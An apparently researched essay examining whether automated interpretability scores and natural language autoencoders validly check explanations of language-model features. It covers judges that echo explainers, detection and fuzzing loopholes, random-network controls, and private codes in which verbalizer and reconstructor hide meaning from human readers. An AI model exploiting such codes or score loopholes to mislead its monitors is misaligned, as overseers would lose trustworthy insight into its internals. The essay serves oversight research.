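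Gorbett and colleagues also tried the Dawid–Skene model as an upper estimate of how often two AI models would accept the same false claim. On film reviews, the true rate was higher than the estimate for most pairs. Kohli tested Dawid–Skene on his panels, along with a method that gives more accurate judges more weight. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

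### Witnesses who tell the same story

Philosophers asked whether agreement alone can make unreliable reports credible before statisticians took up the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the modern debate to a 1946 passage by C. I. Lewis. Lewis considered witnesses who are not very reliable but independently tell the same story. They could have told so many false stories that all telling the same one would be a remarkable coincidence, so the story is probably true.

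Lewis thought this works only if each witness has at least a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that independent witnesses who agree closely enough make the story credible even if none has any credibility alone. If BonJour were right, a researcher could start with explainers she has no reason to trust and come to trust them because they agree.

Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right, given the usual definitions. Suppose the witnesses are independent, meaning that once we know whether the story is true, one witness's report doesn't change the probability that another will give the same report. Suppose also that no single report changes the probability of the story. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and because the reports are independent, their combined ratio is the product of the individual ratios, which is also 1. Agreement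 among independent witnesses can therefore increase credibility only if their individual reports already have some.

BonJour's supporters can reject the definitions. Michael Huemer, who published an early version of the proof in 1997, later came to think the proof defines both independence and lack of credibility badly. He showed that under other definitions agreement can create credibility where there was none, though not that it always does. The original definitions are still much more widely used, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

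The researcher who doesn't know whether her judge is an echo might still find some hope in Olsson's result. The judge may be independent, so its first acceptance has some credibility. That acceptance has a likelihood ratio of about 1.19, which is the average of 0.83 and 0.9 divided by the average of 0.55 and 0.9. If she raised this to the tenth power, as if ten acceptances were independent, her confidence would be 0.85. The correct figure is 0.59, because a judge that is an echo for one label is an echo for all ten. While she is unsure which kind of judge she has, its acceptances are not independent evidence for her, even if it judges each label separately.

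Lewis's point about the number of possible stories suggests that asking two explainers to label the same feature, without seeing each other's answers, is a better design than asking a judge to say yes or no. Suppose each explainer finds the true label half the time, and there are 1,000 equally likely wrong ones. Both find the true label 25% of the time and both choose the same wrong one only 0.025% of the time, so a label they agree on is about 99.9% likely to be right, compared with 50% for a label from one explainer alone.

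But some wrong labels are more likely than others. For a feature whose strongest examples come from a health forum, "requests for medical advice" is a likely mistake. If 80% of each explainer's errors go to the same wrong label, both explainers choose it 16% of the time, and a match is only about 61% likely to be right. This can happen without either explainer copying the other or the two sharing training data, because both rely on the same misleading evidence.

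Matching labels are the simplest form of coherence. Labels for different features can also support each other, as when one feature seems to track rashes and a neighbouring one tablets. Whether such a set deserves more trust than a set of unrelated labels depends on how reliable the sources are, as Bovens and Hartmann (2006) showed with two pairs of claims in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*.

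Suppose two equally reliable explainers, working independently, each label one feature. Let *a*<sub>0</sub> be the probability, before anyone has looked at the labels, that both would be true, *a*<sub>1</sub> the probability that exactly one would be false, and *a*<sub>2</sub> the probability that both would be. Let *x* be the probability that an explainer offers its label if the label is false, divided by the probability that it offers it if the label is true. This is the likelihood ratio turned upside down, so a lower *x* means a better explainer. Once both labels have come in, the probability that both are true is

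*a*<sub>0</sub> / (*a*<sub>0</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*²)

Bovens and Hartmann's numbers are as follows:

| | Both true | One false | Both false | Probability that both are true, *x* = 0.1 | Probability that both are true, *x* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely connected pair | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Closely connected pair | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

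The closely connected labels are mostly either both true or both false. They deserve more confidence than the loosely connected pair if the explainers are good, and less if the explainers are mediocre. So however the two pairs are ranked by coherence, the more coherent pair won't always be the more credible one, even when the explainers are equally reliable. Bovens and Hartmann found the same reversal for sets of three claims that started out equally probable, so it doesn't depend on the different starting probabilities of the two pairs here. A researcher who doesn't know how reliable her explainers are can't tell whether coherence among their labels should raise her confidence.

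### A Bayesian defence of circular evidence

A source's own output can sometimes raise confidence in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument in Alvin Goldman's 1999 book *Knowledge in a Social World* as a Bayesian defence of the value of epistemic circularity. Goldman points out that randomly unreliable eyes would produce contradictory beliefs. Consistent beliefs therefore have a likelihood ratio above 1 in favour of reliable eyes, even though the evidence came from the eyes themselves.

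How much this raises confidence in an explainer depends on the ways the explainer might be unreliable. Suppose the researcher has it label each of ten features twice, using fresh texts the second time. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it is reliable, a 25% chance that it errs at random and a 25% chance that it makes the same mistakes every time. The two labels for a feature would match with probability 0.9 if the explainer is reliable or repeats its mistakes, and with probability 0.3 if it errs at random.

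After one match, her confidence that the explainer is reliable rises from 0.5 to 0.6. After ten it is about 0.67, because she has almost ruled out random error. Adding more features will never raise it further, because matches don't change the odds of reliability against repeated mistakes, which were two to one at the start.

The limit depends on what she believed beforehand. If she had given repeated mistakes a probability of only 5% and random error 45%, ten matches would have raised her confidence from 0.5 to about 0.91. So Goldman's defence works quite well for anyone with good reason to think that repeated mistakes are rare. For explainers, there is evidence that they are not rare, such as the repeated failure to notice syntax across features.

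Goldman also had a broader result about Bayesian reasoning. As Fallis (2002) describes it in *Goldman on probabilistic inference*, someone who starts with accurate estimates of how reliable new evidence is, and updates on it by Bayes' rule, is objectively likely to end up closer to the truth. Fallis objects that being likely to end up closer is less valuable than it sounds, and that accurate estimates are harder to get than Goldman suggests.

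The more serious problem for automated interpretability is that accurate estimates are difficult to get. Suppose the researcher believes that her judge accepts 20% of false labels when it really accepts 90%. Ten acceptances will raise her confidence to 0.98 when it should have stayed at 0.5, even though she applied Bayes' rule correctly. Asking the judge how often it accepts false labels won't help, but she can measure this by giving it labels she already knows are false and counting how many it accepts.

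## Do the subject model's activations provide an independent check?

The strongest reply to the charge of circularity is that a researcher can compare each label's predictions with the subject model's activations instead of asking judges. The explainer does not produce those activations, so the predictions can turn out to be wrong.

Explainers do sometimes perform badly on such tests. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of several versions of a language model. Using only its own descriptions, it then predicted which of 20 new texts activated each neuron. Half of the texts did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time for a version that lets only a few neurons be active at once, but only 56.5% of the time for the most basic ordinary version. It wrote and used the descriptions in both cases, so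 a preference for its own work can't explain the difference.

It is harder to guarantee that a score depends on whether the label is true, and each scoring procedure has its own weak points.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is the procedure that OpenAI introduced in 2023. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out a version for sparse autoencoder features:

1. Researchers run the subject model on 50,000 fragments of text, each 64 tokens long. They record the feature's activation on every token and rescale it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
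2. They find the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show five of them to GPT-4, which writes a label.
3. They give GPT-3.5 the label and ten other fragments, five that activate the feature strongly and five chosen at random. It predicts a number for every token.
4. They calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If *a*<sub>i</sub> is the real activation on token *i*, *s*<sub>i</sub> is the predicted one, and *ā* and *s̄* are the averages, the correlation is

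*r* = Σ(*a*<sub>i</sub> − *ā*)(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a*<sub>i</sub> − *ā*)² × Σ(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s̄*)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Halving every prediction would not change *r*.

The real activations don't depend on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, but the predicted ones depend on how GPT-3.5 interprets the label. For example, the label "Requests for medical advice" doesn't specify whether the feature should activate most strongly on "Can you", on "rash" or on the question mark, so GPT-3.5 has to choose.

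The choice of fragments matters too. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source interpretability software, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A scorer given the overly broad label "the word 'stop'" could predict activation on every "stop" and still get a high correlation, because random fragments seldom contain the word. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested for this problem in an image-recognition network by adding labels where they did not belong. Correlation fell in more than 99% of cases when computed over all the data, but in only about half when computed over a mixture of top-activating and random examples.

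Detection is a simpler task for the scorer than simulation. In EleutherAI's version, researchers divide a feature's activations into ten bands by strength, take five texts from each band and add 20 random texts that don't activate the feature. They give the scorer the label and five texts at a time, and it predicts which of them activate the feature. The researchers then count how often it was right. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost about $125 by detection and $4,700 by simulation.

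The scorer still has to decide whether a text fits the label. For example, a complaint about a doctor's bedside manner may or may not count as a request for medical advice. The scorer can also be right for the wrong reason, since it never has to identify which words activated the feature.

Fuzzing is meant to close that gap by marking tokens. EleutherAI's researchers take 70 activating texts, mark the tokens that activated the feature in 50 of them, and mark about as many other tokens in the remaining 20. The scorer then judges which texts are marked correctly. The instructions in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tell it to accept a text only if every marked token represents the feature.

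For the feature that tracks questions to "you", the marks would probably fall on words like "Can you". A strict scorer given the medical label would reject them because "Can you" is not medical, while a lenient one would accept them as part of a request for advice. The false label could therefore fail or pass fuzzing, depending on how the scorer reads the instructions. Van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing is sensitive to wording. When they rephrased labels without changing their meaning, the consistency of the fuzzing scores was only 0.24 for one subject model and 0.27 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For detection it was 0.82 and 0.93.

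If the scorer misreads a true label, the label's score will usually fall. Misreading a false label can raise its score only if the misreading happens to match the activations. However, the explainer and the scorer might both interpret a label in the same way while people interpret it differently. Atkinson and Feucht report that the OpenAI team considered this possibility and confirmed that people also preferred the explanations with high scores. The concern is more serious when developers train the explainer and the scorer together.

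### Thirty-seven out of forty

Suppose a researcher uses detection to test the label "requests for medical advice" on the feature that really responds to questions addressed to "you". She takes 20 texts that activate the feature, 18 of them medical, and 20 that don't, of which one is medical. The scorer reads every text correctly and follows the label exactly:

| Texts | Number | Prediction from the label | Feature | Correct |
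|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions to "you" | 18 | active | active | 18 |
| Other questions to "you" | 2 | inactive | active | 0 |
| Medical requests not addressed to anyone | 1 | active | inactive | 0 |
| Everything else | 19 | inactive | inactive | 19 |

The false label scores 37 out of 40, or 92.5%, which is very good by the standards of the field. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, with 50 activating and 50 random texts per feature, and the labels for a fully trained autoencoder averaged 90%.

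A likelihood ratio measures how strongly such a score supports the label. Suppose the researcher sees only the total and knows that her scorer misreads one text in 20. If the label were true, the probability of exactly 37 correct answers would be about 0.19. If the label were unrelated to the feature, and every answer was in effect a coin toss, the probability would be about 9 in a billion. The ratio is around 20 million, so she can be practically certain that the label is related to when the feature fires.

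But if the feature responds to questions addressed to "you", the probability of 37 correct answers on these 40 texts is about 0.17, so the likelihood ratio between the two descriptions is only about 1.1. The score is overwhelming evidence against an unrelated label, but it is almost no help in deciding whether the feature tracks medical requests or questions to "you".

She would learn more from the three mistakes than from the total. One of them is "Can you recommend a plumber?", and she can see for herself that the scorer did not misread it. If the label had to cover every text that activates the feature and no others, this text alone would refute it. In practice, researchers tolerate a few misses because features are noisy and scorers make mistakes. They also average scores over hundreds of features, which hides the individual errors.

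Now suppose she writes 20 new texts. Ten are questions to "you" that aren't about medicine, such as "Can you tell me when the library closes?" Ten are third-person statements about medical requests, such as "She is looking for advice about a persistent cough." The label predicts that the feature will activate only on the statements, but the feature activates only on the questions, so the label is wrong on all 20 texts.

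The explainer had no influence over the activations in either test. The tests differ because the two descriptions make different predictions for only three of the original 40 texts, but for all 20 of the new ones. A high score is evidence that a label predicts activations on texts like those in the test better than an unrelated label would. It does not support the label over a rival description that makes the same predictions on those texts. It also does not show that the explainer is reliable about other features, unless researchers picked the tested features at random.

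*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* reports a very similar case with a real feature. A label written in one pass described the feature as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. An agent then tested competing labels, using 12 texts that each label predicted would activate the feature and 12 matched controls, and found that the feature responded mainly to informal French. The same model wrote the first label and refined it, so the improvement came from better tests, not from another model's judgment.

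Researchers can make this kind of discovery more likely by choosing harder texts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds texts that activate a similar feature but not the one under test. If a neighbouring feature did track medical topics, these would include medical texts that do not activate the "you" feature. The study also has two models from different families test each other's labels. This guards against a private code but would not help if both were tested on the same uninformative texts. Testing across the full range of activations also helps, because labels based only on the strongest examples tend to be too narrow.

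The random choice of texts also affects which labels score highest. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new texts from the same collection, the ten features that scored highest on simulation or detection overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict, or less. A researcher who kept only the highest-scoring labels would keep a largely different set each time.

### Scoring with the wrong label, or none

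A simple negative control is to give the scorer another feature's label. If it predicts just as well, it can't be learning much from the labels. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tried this with 49 features of GPT-2 small. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given answers instead of generating text. On passages cut at random from web pages, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right labels and 0.013 when it had shuffled ones. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.194 and 0.019. The drop with shuffled labels is good evidence that these scores depend on what the labels mean.

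Chen also found a way to get high scores without reading a label. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. Its software marks an average of 3.6 tokens in the incorrectly marked texts and 1.9 in the correctly marked ones. Chen wrote a rule that is given the number of marks in the incorrectly marked texts and accepts any text with a different number. Over 1,001 stored tests, the rule's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two kinds of text) was 96.9%. The language models that had read the labels achieved 83.8%.

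This doesn't show that the language models were counting marks. When Chen rearranged the marks so that their number no longer indicated the right answer, the counting rule's accuracy fell to about 50%, but a Llama scorer's accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points. A Gemini scorer may have used a different clue. It was 24 percentage points less likely to accept a correctly marked text if the middle token was unmarked, although such texts may also be harder to judge. For validation, the most important result is that a score of 83.8% means little by itself. Chen recommends counting a score as evidence for a label only if it beats every rule that ignores the label and the score for a shuffled label does not.

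Simulation scores have a related weakness, because a scorer can do fairly well by recognising active texts without knowing which tokens in them are active. Chen separates the two abilities:

*r* = *r*<sub>w</sub> √(1 − *η*²) √(1 − *η̂*²) + *r*<sub>b</sub> *η* *η̂*

Here *r*<sub>w</sub> is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and *r*<sub>b</sub> is the correlation between the texts' averages. *η*² and *η̂*² are the shares of the variation in the real and predicted activations that lie between texts. For 400 of the neurons that OpenAI studied in 2023, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. Predicting each text's average real activation for every token in it would have given an average correlation of 0.288.

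The medical label would get most of its score this way. It picks out the right texts from the health forum, but within each text it points the scorer to "rash" when the feature fires on "you". A researcher who looked at *r*<sub>w</sub> separately might notice the problem. In Chen's test on web pages, however, 0.285 of Jev's score of 0.331 came from within the texts.

### Features of random networks

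In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and found activity that appeared to track the people's emotions. The standard analysis made so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same problem and needs explicit null hypotheses. The simplest null hypothesis is that the finding would also appear in a network of the same design with random weights, which has learned nothing. They fed such a network 300 sentences from film reviews and found several patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive.

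Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to feature labels. They used the Pythia family of language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five conditions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
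- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every input token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

They trained sparse autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the labels and also scored them, mainly by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but the randomised versions scored relatively poorly in the smallest. Only the version with noise as input stayed close to chance.

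The scoring can produce a failing result, as it did with noise. The random networks passed because they still contain something to describe. A given word always enters them as the same vector, and random weights don't erase the differences between words. In one random network, a feature fired on the word "small", and the explainer labeled it as adjectives describing size or things described by their size. This label is too broad, but it predicts activations fairly well.

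So these high scores may be accurate about the labels, but they are misleading as evidence that the subject model has learned a concept. Heap and colleagues similarly claim only that average scores do not reveal whether autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones. They do not deny that such a difference exists, and counting the distinct tokens that activate each feature did separate the two. Features of the random networks mostly fired on one or a few distinct tokens, whereas those in the later layers of the trained models fired on a wider variety.

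Some of the labels from random networks also gave almost no information. One feature fired on the letters "lat", as in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", but its label was a long list that included common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts". According to Atkinson and Feucht, Huang and colleagues had already complained in 2023 that many of the best-scoring explanations of neurons were extremely vague and that predicting activations was not a sufficient test.

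Later work supports the finding but shows that it depends on the method. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also obtained high detection scores from a randomly initialised GPT-2, but the features did not reappear when the researchers trained new autoencoders from different random starting points. Checking for recurrence therefore revealed a problem that the detection scores did not. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features directly in the dimensions of three models, without autoencoders. It measured how well each feature could be told apart from other material, with 0.5 as chance and 0.75 as the threshold for success. No features passed in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 passed in an untrained Mistral 7B, so the control was usually negative with this method.

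Korznikov and colleagues left the subject model unchanged and randomised the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to stay within about 37 degrees of where it began, which still left room for substantial learning. The labels in this version scored 88% on average, compared with 90% for the fully trained autoencoder. In a stricter version, fixed random weights determined which texts activated each feature, and only about 30% of the features scored above 70%. The stricter control therefore distinguished learned features from random ones, but it also showed that a random direction in a trained model can have an accurate label.

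Méloux and colleagues call outperforming a random network "a very low bar". It can show that a finding depends at least partly on training, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that fit the same observations. They describe this as a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data do not single out one answer. The medical label and the correct one both fit 37 of the original 40 texts, and comparing against more random networks would not help to decide between them.

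### Could the input text have been enough?

Tools that put activations into words need a different control. Suppose a subject model reads a sentence about the United States, and an explainer that sees only the subject model's activations is asked for the country's currency and answers "the dollar." The explainer could have inferred from the activations that the text was about the United States, then supplied the currency from its own training. If so, the answer doesn't show whether the subject model had learned the currency.

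*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing two tools with a model that saw the original text and the question but no activations. One tool was a model trained to answer questions about activations, as in LatentQA. The other was Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model while it processes a prompt. The test used six kinds of factual question from earlier evaluations. With Llama-3.1-8B as both subject and explainer, the trained model answered 64% correctly on average, Patchscopes 38%, and the text-only model 64%. With Ministral-8B, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. An explainer could have passed these tests by recovering only the input text from the activations, so passing them is no evidence that it learned more.

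The input text was recoverable from the activations. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct it, then had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstruction. The Llama model did at least as well as the LatentQA-style tool on four of the six kinds of question.

They then designed a test that the tools could not pass from knowledge of the text alone. They trained a subject model on biographies of invented people, including details such as their favourite foods and sports. The model learned these facts, which the explainer had never seen. Both tools scored zero on all six kinds of fact. This shows that the validation can come out negative, though it doesn't show exactly why. In a related experiment, a simple classifier trained on the activations identified only 18% to 38% of such facts, so the facts may have been hard for any method to read.

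The reverse experiment, in which the explainer had learned about the invented people and the subject model had not, is more troubling. An explainer that faithfully reported what the subject model had learned should have scored zero. Instead, the tools gave the "correct" answers 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct ones were probably lucky guesses, but even those guesses had to draw on the explainer's own training. A judge with a list of the facts about the invented people would have marked these answers as true, even though they were false as reports of what the subject model had learned.

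These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly questions with short factual answers, so they don't establish how larger or newer explainers behave, but anyone can run the same control on those. Suppose a natural language autoencoder produces the explanation that a model suspects it is being tested. An auditor can show another model only the conversation and ask what the first model might be thinking. If the second model also mentions a test, the autoencoder's explanation may still be right, but the auditor has no reason yet to think it came from the activations rather than the conversation.

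## What does reconstruction show when explainer and scorer are trained together?

An auditor who doubts a natural language autoencoder's explanation can check its score, which measures how closely the activation rebuilt from the text matches the original. The original activation comes from the subject model, not from either half of the autoencoder. But the half that rebuilds activations was trained on the other half's explanations. Anthropic, which published the method in May 2026, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, but an accurate reconstruction doesn't establish that the explanation is true.

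### From activation to text and back

The explainer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the activation verbalizer, starts as a copy of the subject model. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one token. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The scorer, or activation reconstructor, is another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It takes the explanation as input and outputs an estimate of the original activation.

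Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

ℒ = E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the activation, scaled to length 1, *z* is the verbalizer's explanation of it, AR(*z*) is the reconstruction, and E is the average over many activations and explanations. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − ℒ / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

The vector *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and one only as accurate as the average gives 0.

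The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since each explanation comes with the correct activation. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with training making the explanations that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Plain copies of the subject model can't start this way, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both models a "warm start". They showed Claude Opus 4.5 passages that broke off at a random point and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answer from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from Claude's answer. So the verbalizer first learned what activations mean from Claude's guesses, which it made from the text without access to the activations. The warm start alone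 typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from this style.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't require an explanation to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

### Consistent falsehoods

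Suppose a verbalizer writes "a cake recipe" whenever the activation comes from a request for medical advice, and "a football report" whenever it comes from a misspelt text. With enough examples, the reconstructor learns what each phrase stands for and reconstructs the activations well, even though every explanation would mislead a human reader.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this. Let *σ* be any rule that replaces each possible explanation with a different one, without ever giving two explanations the same replacement. If the verbalizer (AV) applies the rule and the reconstructor reverses it before reading, then

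(AR ∘ *σ*⁻¹) ∘ (*σ* ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The circle means the step on the right happens first. The two changes cancel out, so the reconstructions and the score stay the same. No score can therefore guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Denamganaï adds that high scores and true explanations might still go together in the autoencoders that training actually produces, a question only experiments can settle.

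The loop is still less circular than Roxanne's fuel gauge and closer to the physicist's test of the gas law, which worked only because she didn't recalculate the constant after every measurement. The reconstructor also adjusts to whatever the verbalizer writes, but it then has to reconstruct activations it has not seen before. It will fail if the text carries no information about them or if the verbalizer uses words inconsistently, but it can succeed even if those words mean something else to other readers.

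Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish between picking out an activation and explaining what it does. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If the second claim were instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction. They conclude that a belief based on the second claim is insensitive in Nozick's sense, because a false version could have scored just as well.

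One objection is that the descriptive words must matter, because Anthropic's researchers altered the subject model's behaviour by editing explanations and turning the edits into changes to its activations. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words matter but answer that the evidence came from observing the subject model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score.

### Private codes

A verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a code that depends on details of wording or order that no reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of such a code when they rewrote explanations and measured how much the FVE fell. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but those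 changes also remove information.

Their tests are good at catching codes that depend on exact wording, but they would probably miss the verbalizer that calls medical questions cake recipes. A cake recipe described in French is still a cake recipe, so the reconstructor could still link it to medical questions.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did find private codes in a small artificial setting. The texts came from templates with slots to fill, so Dingeto knew exactly which facts each activation could contain. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. In one case, the verbalizer filled a slot whose content came later in the text than the activation, so the activation could not have contained it. The reconstructor used the invented word as a signal.

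Dingeto exposed the codes by giving the same explanations to a reconstructor that had been trained separately. Changing a claim in one of the coded slots affected the original reconstructor's output 53% to 89% of the time, but the separately trained one's only 8% to 23% of the time. True claims still affected the second reconstructor's output, whereas a reconstructor that was just worse overall would presumably have responded less to those as well.

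Full-size autoencoders show less of this. Denamganaï tested how well a reconstructor could use an explanation to pick out a true description of a conversation. On explanations of Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor trained for Gemma-3-12B did no worse than Qwen's own. On explanations of Gemma, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's in some tests, which suggests that Gemma's explainer and reconstructor share some private conventions. The developers of Neuronpedia, who worked with Anthropic on the release, also gave the reconstructor feature labels from other sources. The results were almost always very bad, but the developers suspect a flaw in their approach, so this is weak evidence of a code.

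### Which claims earn the score?

The autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Their explanations also became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, answers based on the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's explanations went from 83% to 86% correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all these tests.

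Even so, many of the claims in the explanations were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted claims about the input text and checked them. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records got the subject right but cited a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

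The score might still be useful for checking claims if the reconstructor could recognise false ones. The researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims hurt it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Individual cases varied so much that the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims.

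Šekrst and Geld read the result as evidence that the reconstructor responds to closeness rather than truth, arguing that a measure of truth should treat near misses and wild errors alike. That seems too strict. A claim that names the wrong king of the right dynasty is partly true, and a reasonable measure of accuracy could give it some credit. Their other objection, that every deleted claim was about the input text, is harder to answer. It means the experiment did not test whether the reconstructor can recognise false claims about the model's own reasoning, the claims an auditor most needs to check.

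Dingeto used the autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. The replacement noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The real share is probably higher, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the reconstruction stayed good after paraphrasing and became much worse when Dingeto masked the words that carried the content, which suggests that the score depends mostly on the gist.

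Reconstruction may depend even more on the last word, the token that the activation came from. Explanations from the open-model autoencoders usually have three paragraphs, and the third describes this token. According to *Some observations about NLA explanations*, the third paragraph was the important one, and removing the first two did not harm reconstruction much. In *NLA explanations can be shortened*, a small length penalty made explanations of Qwen3-8B about 40% shorter with a fairly small loss of FVE. A reader may therefore spend most of her time on sentences that have little effect on the score.

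### Carthage and the false warm start

The warm start consists of Claude's guesses, so Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested in July 2026 what happens when the guesses are bad. They used Anthropic's training code with Qwen2.5-7B and changed what Claude wrote.

They first added the same sentence to every guess: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with it. Within 100 steps of reconstruction training, about 12% of the total, the sentence had disappeared completely. Because it was the same for every activation, it could not help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it used up part of a 150-token limit.

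In a harder version, they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, for instance by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, but only 0.6% did after 200. At the end, 1,000 explanations contained two mentions, neither admiring, and one referred to Carthage College. Reconstruction training can evidently correct a verbalizer that has learned to add irrelevant opinions.

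Then they asked Claude to work out the important features of each text but write related nonsense in their place. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, so what it wrote was not completely false.

Claude Opus 4.8 measured plausibility by splitting the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and rating each claim against the corresponding text. "Plausible" here means true of the text, because nobody knows exactly what is true of the activation.

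| Warm-start texts | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary guesses (control) | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The false warm start was a serious handicap at first, but training nearly eliminated this handicap without making the explanations much more truthful. In the control run, the explanations became less truthful as the reconstructions improved.

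One reason may be that the false explanations were informative. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese fishing villages for texts about crafts and Japanese pottery for texts about materials, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from these invented details. Correcting the verbalizer could then lower the score for a while, because the reconstructor would not yet be trained on the corrected text. Dropping the sentence about Carthage did not lower the score.

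The correctly quoted last words are probably another reason. When Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder on only the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary guesses, it reached an FVE of 0.67, almost as high as the control. The 0.7% figure also looks slightly worse than it is, because a claim that quotes the last word correctly but misdescribes its role is mostly false, yet still contains the fact most useful for reconstruction.

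The experiment used one fairly small, dated model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of what Anthropic used for the same model. The judge was also a language model, but it saw the source text, so its verdicts are much more informative than if it had seen only the explanation. It could not check claims about the subject model's processing, so an explanation that misdescribed the text might still have correctly reported the subject model's own mistake about it. That could explain some of the claims, but hardly 99% of them.

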